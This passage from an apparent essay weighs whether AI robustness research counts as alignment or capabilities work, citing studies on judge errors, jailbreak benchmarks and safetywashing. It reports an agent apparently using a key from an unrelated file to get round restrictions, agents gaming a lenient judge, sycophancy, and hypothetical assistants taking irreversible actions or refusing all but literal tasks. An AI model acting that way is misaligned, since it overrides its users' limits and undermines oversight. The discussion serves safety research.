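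Nguyen and colleagues checked their own judge more directly. They used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to decide whether agents had been compromised, then compared some of its decisions with those of people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o mini scored 0.53, while a committee of three models scored 0.92. GPT-4o mini tended to miss compromises. This was a modest problem for a benchmark, but it could be a serious one in training, because an agent rewarded by that judge could improve its score either by resisting attacks or by being compromised in ways the judge doesn't detect.

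Even a judge with superhuman average skill can make large errors. KataGo contains a network that estimates its chance of winning. In games KataGo lost to Wang's adversary, this estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost its ring of stones. The adversary was trained to win, not to fool this estimate, but it won by reaching positions where the estimate was badly wrong.

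Developers have more control over training than over criminals. They can stop training before the model has searched too far for the judge's errors, combine several judges, have people check a sample of answers, and retrain the judge on the errors they find. A more capable judge should also make fewer errors. But a more capable model can search for the remaining errors more effectively, and the nine rounds of repair in Go show that fixing each discovered weakness may not be enough.

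This complicates the plan to solve motivation first and leave competence to the industry. If developers use a judge to teach a model good motives, the judge's mistakes can affect the motives the model learns. The judge therefore needs to withstand this search before developers can rely on the motives it helped produce.

### How much came from scale?

Scale alone has produced very little demonstrable adversarial robustness. Zaremba and colleagues describe the gains from larger pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, as "limited (if any)" without adversarial training. They also cite a comparison in which models trained with more computing power were, if anything, less robust when tested with harmful requests. Howe and colleagues found that robustness improved with size on some tasks, but they found no consistent pattern.

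Scale has done more to make other defences effective than to protect models by itself. Larger models learn more from each adversarial example, and models that can reason for longer are better at applying clear rules under attack. Longer reasoning is the best evidence here that ordinary progress improves robustness, because developers wanted it for other reasons and it needed no training against particular attacks. But someone still has to write clear rules, and longer reasoning can make models more vulnerable if attackers can see it.

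## Can a well-meaning AI limit the harm from its own mistakes?

AI systems may keep making some serious mistakes as they improve, so the argument also depends on how much harm those mistakes do. Christiano and Shah expected a well-meaning AI to keep the harm small by asking for guidance when unsure and avoiding irreversible, high-impact actions while it became more competent.

Shah compared such an AI to an employee. Most employees have a sense of which decisions need a manager's approval. The AI would have to predict which actions a person would find crazy and get approval before taking them, which wouldn't require a perfect understanding of "irreversible" or "high-impact". People could widen its duties gradually, and they would think for a long time before approving anything with a large impact.

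Christiano expected the AI to start out poor at understanding its user and noticing ambiguous requests, and hoped it would get better at both without ever working against the user. Wei Dai, who had objected to Christiano ranking motivation above other problems, thought this early stage would be dangerous. He argued that until the AI understood people about as well as a human does, it would either refuse everything but the most literal tasks or make mistakes such as hacking a bank when asked to make money. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that determine how dangerous an assistant is, and that such an AI need not be much more dangerous than a human assistant.

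### When should an assistant ask?

Christiano's assistant had to decide whether to ask about the fruit. If *p* is the chance that the AI's best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is wrong, and *c* is the loss from interrupting someone, the AI should ask whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose an assistant finds two customer records that look like duplicates. There is a 2% chance that they belong to different people, and merging them by mistake would cost $1,000. The expected loss is $20, so it is worth using $5 of an employee's time to ask. But if the assistant estimates the chance at 0.1%, it will calculate an expected loss of $1 and merge the records without asking. It will do the same if it gets the chance right but estimates the cost of a mistake at only $100.

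Because the assistant means well, it cares about the company's losses, but it may still not know how large they are or how likely it is to be wrong.

### Reorganising a company's records

Imagine a manufacturer asks this assistant to reorganise 100,000 old records. The assistant wants exactly what the company wants but doesn't know everything the staff know. A folder of blurry scans holds the only signed copies of some contracts. Auditors rely on the dates of certain files, and copying those files will change the dates. Another folder lists salaries, and only two managers may read it.

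| Safeguard | What the AI needs besides good intent | Harm that could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when told to | The ability to stop | Damage done before anyone notices |
| Keep an honest log of changes | Basic record-keeping | Errors that nobody spots in the log |
| Keep all the originals for a year | Nothing about what the files contain | Staff read the salary list |
| Ask before merging doubtful records | A sense of which records are doubtful | Two customers confidently treated as one |
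| Warn of side effects | Knowledge of the side effects | Auditors lose the original dates |

Stopping, logging and keeping the originals all work even if the assistant doesn't know which files matter. The company could also enforce much of this with ordinary software, regardless of the assistant's motives. Good motives still help, because a well-meaning assistant won't look for a way around the restrictions. The PocketOS agent apparently did look for one when it used a key from an unrelated file.

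An assistant has to recognise its own ignorance to know when to ask for help or warn people. Suppose it makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, and staff have time to check 5,000 of them. If 800 of the mistakes are among the 5,000 decisions it is least sure about, staff can catch those and leave only 200. With an equally well-meaning assistant whose confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, checking 5,000 decisions would catch about 50 mistakes and leave 950. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents had become better at telling their failures from their successes on one benchmark but not on the other.

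### What counts as irreversible?

An AI assistant that keeps the original files can undo a deletion but not a disclosure. If it puts a salary list in a shared folder, it can move the file back, but staff who have read the list will still know what their colleagues earn.

Dai made a more general version of this point. Nobody can undo all the consequences of an action. When people call an action reversible, they mean that they can undo the consequences that matter to them, so an AI can't identify reversible actions without some idea of what matters.

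He accepted that caution could work if the AI were only slightly unsure about people's values, because it could avoid anything that would be a disaster under any value system it took seriously. But an AI that was very unsure would have to take many value systems seriously, and almost any action might be an irreversible disaster under one of them. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might think all available resources should go towards preventing the colonisation of space, so that spending them on anything else could be an irreversible loss.

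Shah replied that he had something less demanding in mind, closer to keeping things as they are. Another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, argued that an AI can have a sensible notion of low impact while assuming almost nothing about what people value. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action according to how much it changes the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals, which can be simple or even random. Burning the company's archive would change the assistant's ability to achieve many goals that involve the records, while renaming one folder would change it very little. Turner said his then-unpublished experiments supported this. He conceded that the method would probably miss some losses that matter only under complicated human values, but expected those losses to be negligible.

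The reply shows that an AI may be able to avoid many disasters without first solving ethics. The salary list is a harder case because moving one file to a shared folder barely changes what the assistant can do but could badly damage the company. Keeping to what people would consider normal has a similar weakness, since a supervisor might have approved work on mirror life before scientists warned about it.

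In a separate discussion with Christiano, another commenter argued that an AI can consult people about high-impact decisions only if it recognises them. It would have to learn to recognise them from examples and then do so in unfamiliar cases, so it would face the usual problem of distribution shift. Christiano disagreed that an AI that failed at this would be resisting human control. He wrote that it might destroy something valuable because it didn't realise a decision was morally important, but it would still be willing to accept correction.

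That answer defends the AI's motives but doesn't prevent the loss. An AI with good motives may need much less competence, since an assistant that knows when to stop and ask can be ignorant about much else. But it must be robustly good at recognising when the stakes are high, including in situations unlike its training.

### Can people give safe answers?

Asking people also helps only if they give good answers. Dai compared a human supervisor to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes, confused about its own goals, and tested only under a narrow range of conditions. A much more capable AI couldn't safely ask such a supervisor about every action it was considering. It would have to break each choice into smaller questions that a person could handle, then infer from the answers what the person would have said about the whole choice. If it did this badly, it could draw the wrong conclusion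 or change the supervisor's values.

He described several ways in which a well-meaning AI might corrupt people's values:

- It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up.
- It could offer them something irresistible, like a far more addictive version of video games or social media.
- While looking for ways to improve the world, it could find proposals that appeal to flaws in people's judgement.
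- It could sincerely offer a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

An AI that submits whichever plan it predicts people will like best will tend to find bad plans that people overrate, even if it doesn't want to deceive anyone. In the same way, training an AI to score well with a judge tends to find the judge's errors.

Dai calls such weaknesses "human safety problems", and he counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter replied that reflection is the danger and instinct is the safety check. Someone might reason their way to a grand theory of society that requires killing a whole class of people, yet feel instinctively that this is wrong. If the commenter is even partly right, helping people understand their values can be a high-impact action. An AI that tries to help in this way while waiting to become more competent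 could do harm by doing it badly.

Shah thought an AI could learn a lot from history, for example that power corrupts and that people have disliked the results. He didn't know how it should handle dangers that have no historical precedent.

Christiano agreed that the corruption of values was a real problem but wanted to treat it separately from alignment. He thought that once alignment was solved, people who cared about the problem would have a reasonable way to protect themselves by keeping their reflection apart from the pressures of competition. In the extreme case, someone could think in isolation at their own pace and take control of their resources only when they were ready. In his view, the main obstacle was that most people don't care much about how their values change. Dai replied that this made it more valuable to build protection into AI systems, because it would be easier to persuade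 a few designers than all of the users.

Christiano and Dai disagreed about the size of the risk. Christiano guessed that, if AI soon became clearly superhuman, alignment failures might destroy about 20% of the future's value, and that work on how values change might do a tenth as much good as the same effort spent on alignment. Dai thought that badly motivated AI and the corruption of values by well-meaning AI were comparable risks, each above 20% in that scenario. These were personal guesses, and neither had a model that could settle the disagreement.

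Dai and Christiano disagreed less about what to do in practice. Dai estimated in 2018 that about 20 people worked full-time on AI motivation and nobody worked on the corruption of values. If the number of researchers should be proportional to the risk, even a risk one-tenth as large would justify two people. Christiano thought motivation was the larger problem, but he accepted a ratio of about ten to one and agreed that the corruption of values, a problem on the competence side, needed researchers.

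### Defending people against manipulation

An AI may not have time to learn if someone else's AI is already trying to manipulate its user. If Alice wants to manipulate Bob, her AI may help her even if it is aligned in Christiano's sense, because it is trying to do what she wants. Bob's AI then has to recognise the manipulation and explain it to him convincingly. Asking Bob what to do is a poor safeguard, because Alice is trying to distort his judgement.

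Dai also expected an AI with a simple goal to have an advantage over one that serves someone with complicated values and moral doubts. The first has a clear goal to protect and promote, but the second has to defend its user's values while helping the user discover what they are.

Shah had called this problem less urgent because it seemed further away, but when Dai asked why, he said he no longer liked that reason. He suggested instead that developers would, for economic reasons, have to make aligned AI systems as capable as unaligned ones, and that the aligned systems could defend their users. But he recognised that defence might be much harder than attack, and said he was confused about the topic.

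Ordinary progress might supply some of this defence, since people will pay for protection against fraud. But they are less likely to complain about successful manipulation, because a person whose values it has changed may be happy with the result.

### Skills that improve at different speeds

Dai worried more broadly that technological progress would outrun moral and philosophical progress. He thought that a technology that made people smarter would probably speed up both about equally, but that AI might speed up technological progress much more. Shah agreed with this comparison.

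Differences in feedback could produce such a gap. They may explain why models that handled long software tasks in METR's tests still judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. AI may also get better at persuasion quickly, because it can learn almost at once whether its argument changed someone's mind, but it may take decades to find out whether the argument was right.

A gap like this increases the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. As an invented example, suppose AI helps a company design 100 new products a year, and the company can properly assess the social effects of 100 a year. The number of designs then doubles every year, while the company's capacity to assess them doubles every two years. After four years, the company would have 1,600 new designs a year but could assess only 400. A cautious AI would hold back the other 1,200, and a competitor that skipped the assessments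 could sell four times as many products. Dai raised this disadvantage with Shah, who agreed that it would make the problems harder to solve.

Shah was unsure whether people would deal with this without special effort. He thought humanity would eventually have to solve metaphilosophy, the problem of how to make progress on philosophical questions. People might realise this for themselves and solve it after building a well-motivated AI, but he was "quite unsure" whether they would. If the AI's operators agreed that the problem needed solving, he expected a well-motivated AI to help them. If they didn't, he was very pessimistic about the AI solving it anyway, because it would be trying to do what they wanted.

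Shah therefore saw this mainly as a problem of social coordination, and was weakly optimistic that people would manage it. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't also make the problem of AI motivation less urgent, since people could coordinate to delay AI until they had solved it. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on limits for something new than to interrupt something already under way. Dai then asked whether that reasoning would have justified relying on people to stop AI development when AI was new. This is a fair challenge, because people did not stop it.

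Dai preferred to also look for technical solutions, such as an AI that helps with philosophical questions at least as much as with technical ones. A user could ask it whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether an argument was sound or merely persuasive. Christiano also thought it promising to improve AI's relative ability at such problems, by breaking hard questions into smaller ones or having AI systems debate each other. On this view, developers need to choose which skills to improve rather than wait for general capability to rise.

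### Catastrophic plans made in good faith

Shah expected incompetence to cause mostly small problems. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of alignment, objected that a well-intentioned AI's mistake could be a sophisticated plan that was catastrophic for its user.

The assistant reorganising the manufacturer's records could do this on a small scale. Suppose it misreads a new privacy law and concludes that the company must erase all its customer data by midnight. It removes the data from the live system, finds the backups, and asks the company's partners to destroy their copies. Its goal is good and it carries out every step skilfully, but it is wrong about what the law requires. A more capable assistant with the same false belief would do more damage. It might not ask first, because it is certain it has understood the law.

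In Kosoy's own, much stranger example, an AI called Alpha comes to believe it is in a simulation controlled by a hostile AI called Beta. Beta has arranged the simulated world so that the user there would approve some irreversible action. Alpha takes that action because it believes the user wants it, and the harm happens in the real world.

Shah agreed that such a case was possible in theory but said it would be "quite surprising", especially if developers had tried to train the AI to be corrigible (roughly, to help people stay in control of it and correct it). If Alpha could predict that its real user would object but went ahead anyway, it wouldn't be corrigible and could hardly be called well-meaning. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not predict an objection, because the user it believed it had would say yes. A real user might also say yes after being manipulated. She added that if safety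 depends on corrigibility, good intent alone isn't enough.

They disagreed partly about what good intent means. Kosoy asked whether an AI would still be well-meaning if it tried to learn what a user wanted from the user's behaviour, made bad assumptions, and ended up with a completely wrong goal. Shah said it would not, though he admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. Excluding every such case can make it true by definition that well-meaning AI systems rarely cause disasters. But an AI that counts as well-meaning then becomes harder to build, and some of what looked like problems of competence become problems of motivation.

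Measurements of how models fail are of only limited help. The *Hot Mess* study, which Anthropic describes on its research blog, builds on a survey in which experts ranked people, animals, AI models and organisations separately by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. If the errors of advanced AI are mostly inconsistent, long plans built on a single mistake should be less common. But a firmly held false belief about a law would produce the same error every time.

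A well-meaning AI's mistake can also lead to harm by another system that lacks its good motives. Dai imagined an AI that faithfully imitates a well-meaning person and can consult a superintelligent question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the machine begins to pursue a harmful goal. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor expected the result. Christiano said that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. He gave a similar example in which a well-meaning AI builds an unaligned one. In both cases, the original AI's willingness to accept correction may no longer help, because a different system is causing the harm.

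Kosoy wanted a mathematical guarantee that the AI would begin with actions that were safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking suitably limited questions, and would learn from there. Shah doubted that such proofs could rest on realistic assumptions about the world. He defended work on motivation with an analogy about determining whether 21 coin flips produce more heads than tails. A machine with a 1% chance of misreporting each flip is easy to build and gives the right answer about 97% of the time. A perfect machine has only a 50% chance of being finished in time, so someone who tries to build it, and guesses if it isn't ready, will be right only 75% of the time.

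Shah used this example only to show why an easier, less robust method can be the better choice. The method works because a few misreported flips rarely change the majority. Many of an AI's mistakes similarly have little effect on the overall result, and a well-meaning AI that asks questions and accepts correction could probably keep them small. But if the assistant erases the company's customer data and every copy of it, the data is lost even if the assistant had already filed thousands of records correctly.

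## Is robustness research alignment work or capabilities work?

A researcher who wants to stop an AI assistant from erasing customer data by mistake may have trouble getting the work funded as AI safety. A funder could object that the research makes the assistant more useful, so the company that sells it should pay. The researcher could answer that safety research exists to prevent disasters. They may both be right about the project, because people classify research by at least four different tests:

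1. Which failure does the work address?
2. How much general capability does it add?
3. Would industry do it anyway?
4. How much does it lower the chance of a catastrophe?

### Which failure does the work address?

By Christiano's definition, robustness research is alignment work only if it affects what an AI is trying to do, so teaching a well-meaning assistant to read privacy law correctly doesn't count. Jan Leike's *What is the alignment problem?* instead defines a system as capable if it can do the task a person intended, and aligned if it does that task as well as it could. By these definitions, a failure comes from a capability problem, an alignment problem or both.

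This definition doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do. One of Leike's examples of misalignment is a computer that restarts without saving a file its owner wanted to keep. He also counts a language model making things up as misalignment, since people who ask a question usually want a true answer even if they don't say so.

A chatbot on Air Canada's website made an error that the two definitions could classify differently. Rabanser and colleagues recount that it told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after he travelled. He bought a full-price ticket to fly to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its real policy didn't allow one. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages.

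Suppose the chatbot was trying to help and could have found the real policy. Its wrong answer was a competence failure by Christiano's definition but an alignment failure by Leike's, since it could have done the task properly and didn't. A project that taught chatbots to check the policy before answering would be competence research to Christiano and alignment research to Leike.

Leike concedes that it is often hard to establish what a system could have done, and says this is why he used to lump alignment and capabilities together. Repeated runs help. If an agent completes a task in three of five identical attempts, it evidently could do the task, so its two failures would be alignment problems. Oddly, inconsistency, which the Princeton study treats as a matter of reliability, would then belong largely to alignment research. Leike could avoid this by requiring that the agent be able to do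 the task *every time*, but then its lapses would become capability problems.

Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly still. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch noted that the word can mean getting an AI either to *try* to do what someone wants or to *succeed* in doing it. Under the second meaning, robustness research is alignment research whenever it helps an AI do what its operator wants.

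Research on distribution shift can also address both goals and skills. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) puts robustness and alignment under separate headings. But its robustness section includes "competent errors", such as when an assistant that knows how to book flights chooses the wrong destination. If the assistant had learned to pursue the wrong goal, like the mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese, Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralisation. Research on how to fix it could therefore be classified as either robustness or alignment work.

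### How much general capability does it add?

Safety research can make AI systems more capable as a side effect, which researchers call a capability externality. For example, two teams might each halve the number of invoices an AI agent pays to the wrong supplier. One team adds a check that compares the payee with the contract, and the agent gets no better at anything else. The other team trains a model that reasons better about everything, including invoices. Only the second team contributes much to general capability.

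Some reliability researchers welcome the side effect of speeding up AI development. Rabanser and colleagues are confident that measuring reliability helps with "accelerating model development", because developers have to understand why agents fail before they can build more capable ones. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could see this as a reason not to fund the work.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They first gave each language model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To calculate it, they put the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most.

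With only two positively correlated benchmarks, each would get a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. With the real benchmarks, a single combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The researchers then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

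The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues considered correlations below 40% low. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that image classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
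| Brier score | Calibration and accuracy together | 95.5% |
| ANLI | Questions written to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks altered to fool earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Calibration error | Gap between confidence and accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with added text found by automated search | −28.4% |
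| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD | Small, deliberately chosen changes to images | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another model keeps rewriting | −42.8% |

For the two image tests, the researchers measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. For the two calibration measures, they used accuracy on the same questions.

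The older robustness tests mostly measure capability. ANLI's questions fooled leading language models when people wrote them, but better models now answer them much as they answer other questions. AdvGLUE alters tasks that already had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, and the alterations made little difference to what it measures. But on tests that use jailbreaks and altered images, more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to attack. Ren and colleagues want researchers to check how much each test overlaps with capability instead of guessing, because people could have argued beforehand that all of these tests measured something separate.

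The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The Princeton study's overall reliability score has a similar problem because it uses a Brier score to measure predictability. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76 out of 1 on predictability, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither agent's confidence indicates which tasks it failed. Ren and colleagues recommend comparing models by calibration error instead.

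This test doesn't clearly favour research on motives over research on robustness. Scores on MT-Bench, a popular alignment benchmark that measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. People prefer answers from smarter models, so a developer can raise the score by making a model smarter. But more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred (capability had a −66.8% correlation with avoiding sycophancy). MT-Bench doesn't measure intent in Christiano's sense, so its result is weak evidence about whether capable models mean well.

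All these figures come from models much weaker than those of 2026, and some are uncertain even for the models tested. With 26 models, a 95% confidence interval for the calibration error result runs from roughly −20% to 55%. The 2026 studies of prompt injection by Dziemian and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues also found only weak correlations between robustness and capability, though in these studies more capable models were slightly more robust. They used different attacks and measured capability with a single test, so they don't replicate Ren's results.

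### What a high correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to move away from problems on which performance is highly correlated with capability, because greater capability will probably solve them. This is a statistical version of the argument that safety researchers can leave competence to industry. But a high correlation shows only that a property tends to improve with capability, not that it will improve enough or soon enough.

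Suppose five models, from least to most capable, make a serious error in 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of jobs. The rank correlation between safety and capability is 100%, but the best model still makes a serious error in one job out of a hundred. The correlation would also be 100% if the error rates were 5%, 4.9%, 4.8%, 4.7% and 4.6%, because it depends only on the order of the models. It doesn't show how fast error rates are falling.

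A benchmark can also miss the part of a problem that matters most. A classifier that does well on difficult photographs may still fail on a one-in-a-billion scene. Ren and colleagues limit their advice to benchmarks that capture the safety property people care about, but when failures are very rare, people may not know whether a benchmark does.

Safety research can produce a high correlation between robustness and capability. Ren and colleagues think a good safety technique should make models safer as they scale, and that researchers should then move on to other problems. If every developer adopted such a technique, a later study might find that robustness rose steadily with capability, and someone who looked only at that study could conclude that nobody had needed to work on robustness. Adversarial training could have this effect, since Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed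 fewer examples to learn from it.

The correlation compares different models, but a project's externality is the change it makes to one model, so the correlation doesn't measure that either. To measure it, a team would have to apply its technique to a fixed model and test general capability before and after. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have tried to make such controls standard but often drop them later, because the easiest way to raise a score on a popular benchmark is to use a better model.

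They also warn that a better safety score may not mean lower overall risk. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, more capable models tended to score worse on safety, with correlations between −81% and −88%. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes for an honest user but also be more useful to a terrorist.

### Would industry do it anyway?

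Companies have a clear reason to work on everyday reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Critch thought research on robustness to changing conditions had never been especially neglected and never would be, because companies need it to launch products. He rated its neglect at 5 out of 10 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and predicted a rating of 1 by 2030. He made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, where he thought robustness had received too little attention, though this was less true by 2020.

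Hendrycks and colleagues agree that developers have incentives to make systems *partly* robust, but argue that these incentives rarely extend to extreme events outside anyone's experience. Even a stop sign can appear in unexpected ways, such as on a shirt, on the side of a bus or held upside down by a police officer, and a self-driving car has to know when to ignore it. They expect future AI systems to operate in larger and more closely connected environments, where unusual events could have worse effects. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes.

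Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that competition can outweigh a company's interest in safety. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid crashes, but they say it took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its rivals. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators might have prevented the crashes, but Hendrycks and colleagues think strong safety rules almost always come after a disaster.

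Critch and Hendrycks disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Critch was mostly thinking of the robustness that keeps a product working when conditions change, while Hendrycks and his colleagues were also thinking of robustness to once-in-a-century events. A company can eagerly pay for the first kind and still neglect the second. Some adversarial work also has wide support outside the safety field. In a later post he co-wrote, Hendrycks called adversarial robustness well known among machine learning researchers, but said that other problems, such as making AI systems averse to seeking power, were extremely neglected.

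Commercial development can also make a safety property worse before improving it. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in the base models they were made from. The Princeton researchers later found much better calibration in recent agents, and suspected that companies had trained them for it. If so, this fits the view that developers fix problems once they notice them, though people used badly calibrated models in the meantime.

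The Princeton researchers predicted in AI as Normal Technology that poor reliability would continue to hold back deployment unless researchers and developers worked on reliability separately from accuracy. They estimated that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability stopped being a concern. They expected going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

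But companies have a strong reason to make that effort if they can't sell unreliable agents for important work. So the prediction supports the claim that reliability needs dedicated research more than the claim that *safety* researchers have to do it. Companies are least likely to do the work when a system is reliable enough to sell but could still, in rare cases, cause a disaster.

### How much does it lower the chance of a catastrophe?

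Critch gave research on robustness to changing conditions a score of 1 out of 10 for how much it helps prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called all his scores "entirely subjective". His first reason for the low score was that companies would mostly use the research to release more AI products sooner. His second was that researchers in the field rarely think deeply about how society works, so they may not foresee the effects of the technologies they help build.

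This score is weak support for the view that safety researchers should work on AI motives instead, because Critch also gave only 1 out of 10 to preference learning, in which AI systems learn what people want. He thought that aligning one AI with one person would do little to prevent disasters that arise from the interactions of many people and many AI systems. He gave his highest scores, 8 out of 10, to interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and to research on holding AI systems and their makers accountable.

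Christiano challenged the first reason in a reply to Critch. He suspected Critch of assuming that companies release a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. He found it more plausible that they weigh qualities such as reliability and speed together. More robustness research would then make products slower but more reliable.

Suppose a system starts with four points for reliability and four for speed, and gains one point of each per year. A company that requires a total of ten points will release it after one year, with five points for each. If researchers add an extra point of reliability at the start, the released system will be more reliable, with 5.5 points for reliability and 4.5 for speed, but the company will release it six months earlier.

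If the company instead waits only for five points of reliability, the extra point brings the release forward by a year and leaves the product no more reliable at launch. Critch confirmed that this was more or less his view. He thought reliability mattered so much in decisions to deploy a technology that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. He didn't want people to fear robustness research for speeding up AI, but he didn't think it contributed much directly to humanity's long-term future.

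Both models assume that the company can tell when its system is reliable enough to release. But a one-in-a-million disaster may not affect the company's estimate of reliability. Research that finds such a fault could delay the release, or let the company fix something it would otherwise have shipped. Critch's objection is therefore stronger against work on common errors than against work on rare ones. A reassuring test could still lead a company to release a system too early, which Rabanser and colleagues list among the risks of their own metrics.

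Critch described a problem that robustness research might help with. Suppose people will use an AI system a million times, and a single failure could be catastrophic. To be even 55% sure that every use will be safe, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. A thousand safe uses under controlled conditions provide nowhere near that assurance, especially if conditions keep changing. Christiano replied that the field Critch had rated so low basically exists to find out whether a system will keep a property outside training. He said many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that its developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it during training.

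That would include bad motives that emerge only in new situations, as well as mistakes. If so, a method that reliably made an AI system behave in use as it did in training could prevent both. Its value would depend on how well it prevented the most dangerous behaviour, which may be the hardest to provoke in training.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that regulators can set higher standards when researchers have already shown how to meet them. Critch makes nearly the same argument about research in general. He says a company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the necessary technique is ten years away than when it is one year away. He applied this to areas such as fairness and interpretability, but it also applies to the rare-failure estimates that insurers and regulators would need.

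Researchers can also expect accident-like failures and still prioritize work on goals. Hägele and colleagues do so in the *Hot Mess* paper, concluding that research on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes relatively more important. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, and goal misspecification is rewarding the wrong thing.

This conclusion makes sense if developers unintentionally built most of the remaining wrong goals into training. But someone who expects accidents could just as reasonably put more money into preventing them. The choice depends on how much harm an accident could do compared with a badly specified goal, and measuring inconsistency can't show that.

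### Who pays, and under what name?

Organisations that want safer AI and companies that want better products can support the same measurements. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues thank Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of scientific research, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work, for their support. OpenAI and Google, whose models they tested, provided computing credits. These acknowledgements don't show which budget the money came from or why each funder gave it.

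The researchers have also presented the study in different ways. In the paper, they call their subject reliability and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user never intended. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information, uses the same results as evidence about security, on the grounds that agents are unreliable even when nobody attacks them. A funder who goes by the label could count this work as reliability, safety or security research.

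### Five projects

The table applies the four tests to five kinds of robustness research. The entries are judgements rather than measurements, and a different version of a project could get a different answer.

| Project | Failure it addresses | General capability added | Would industry do it? | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer coding errors | Lack of skill or care | Large | Yes | Small reduction at best, and a possible increase if it speeds up AI development |
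| Better calibration | Not knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong | Small | Partly | Moderate reduction if people check doubtful cases |
| Rare-failure estimation | Any failure that someone can specify | Very small | Only for failures that are common enough to be costly | Potentially large reduction, but the methods are immature |
| Adversarial training | Errors that an attacker can trigger | Usually small | Yes, against attacks that customers notice | Moderate reduction, with gaps against new attacks |
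| Robust reward models | A judge's errors that teach another model bad behaviour | Potentially large | Yes, where people can check the results | Potentially large reduction where they can't |

Reducing coding errors is the clearest case of capabilities work, because customers pay for correct code and the same skill helps developers build more powerful AI. A narrower project, such as stopping agents from deleting live databases without permission, would add little general capability and would deal with the errors that are hardest to undo. It might even be alignment work by Leike's definition, since an agent that can ask for permission but doesn't is doing worse than it could.

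Better calibration adds little skill, but it can let people delegate more because they know which answers to check. This makes it useful commercially as well as for safety. It doesn't help when a system has good reason to be confident in general but is wrong in a particular case, such as when an agent that is nearly always right about the law misreads one.

Estimating rare failures scores best on the second and third tests. It doesn't make a model better at its job, and companies have little reason to pay for it. It can cover failures caused by bad motives as well as those caused by a lack of skill, provided someone can describe the behaviour to look for. But an estimate prevents failures only if someone acts on it.

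Adversarial training is harder to classify because its purpose varies. A bank may use it to stop fraudsters from tricking its payment agent, which is ordinary security work. Google DeepMind's safety plan includes the same basic technique as a defence against misalignment, because a search for inputs that make a model behave badly may also reveal bad motives. The capability a project adds also depends on the attacks it uses, as the difference between ANLI and the jailbreaks shows.

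A reward model scores another model's answers during training. Making it more robust is alignment work even by Christiano's narrow definition, because its scoring errors can affect what the trained model will try to do. This robustness matters most for what Leike calls the "hard problem of alignment", aligning AI systems on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate.

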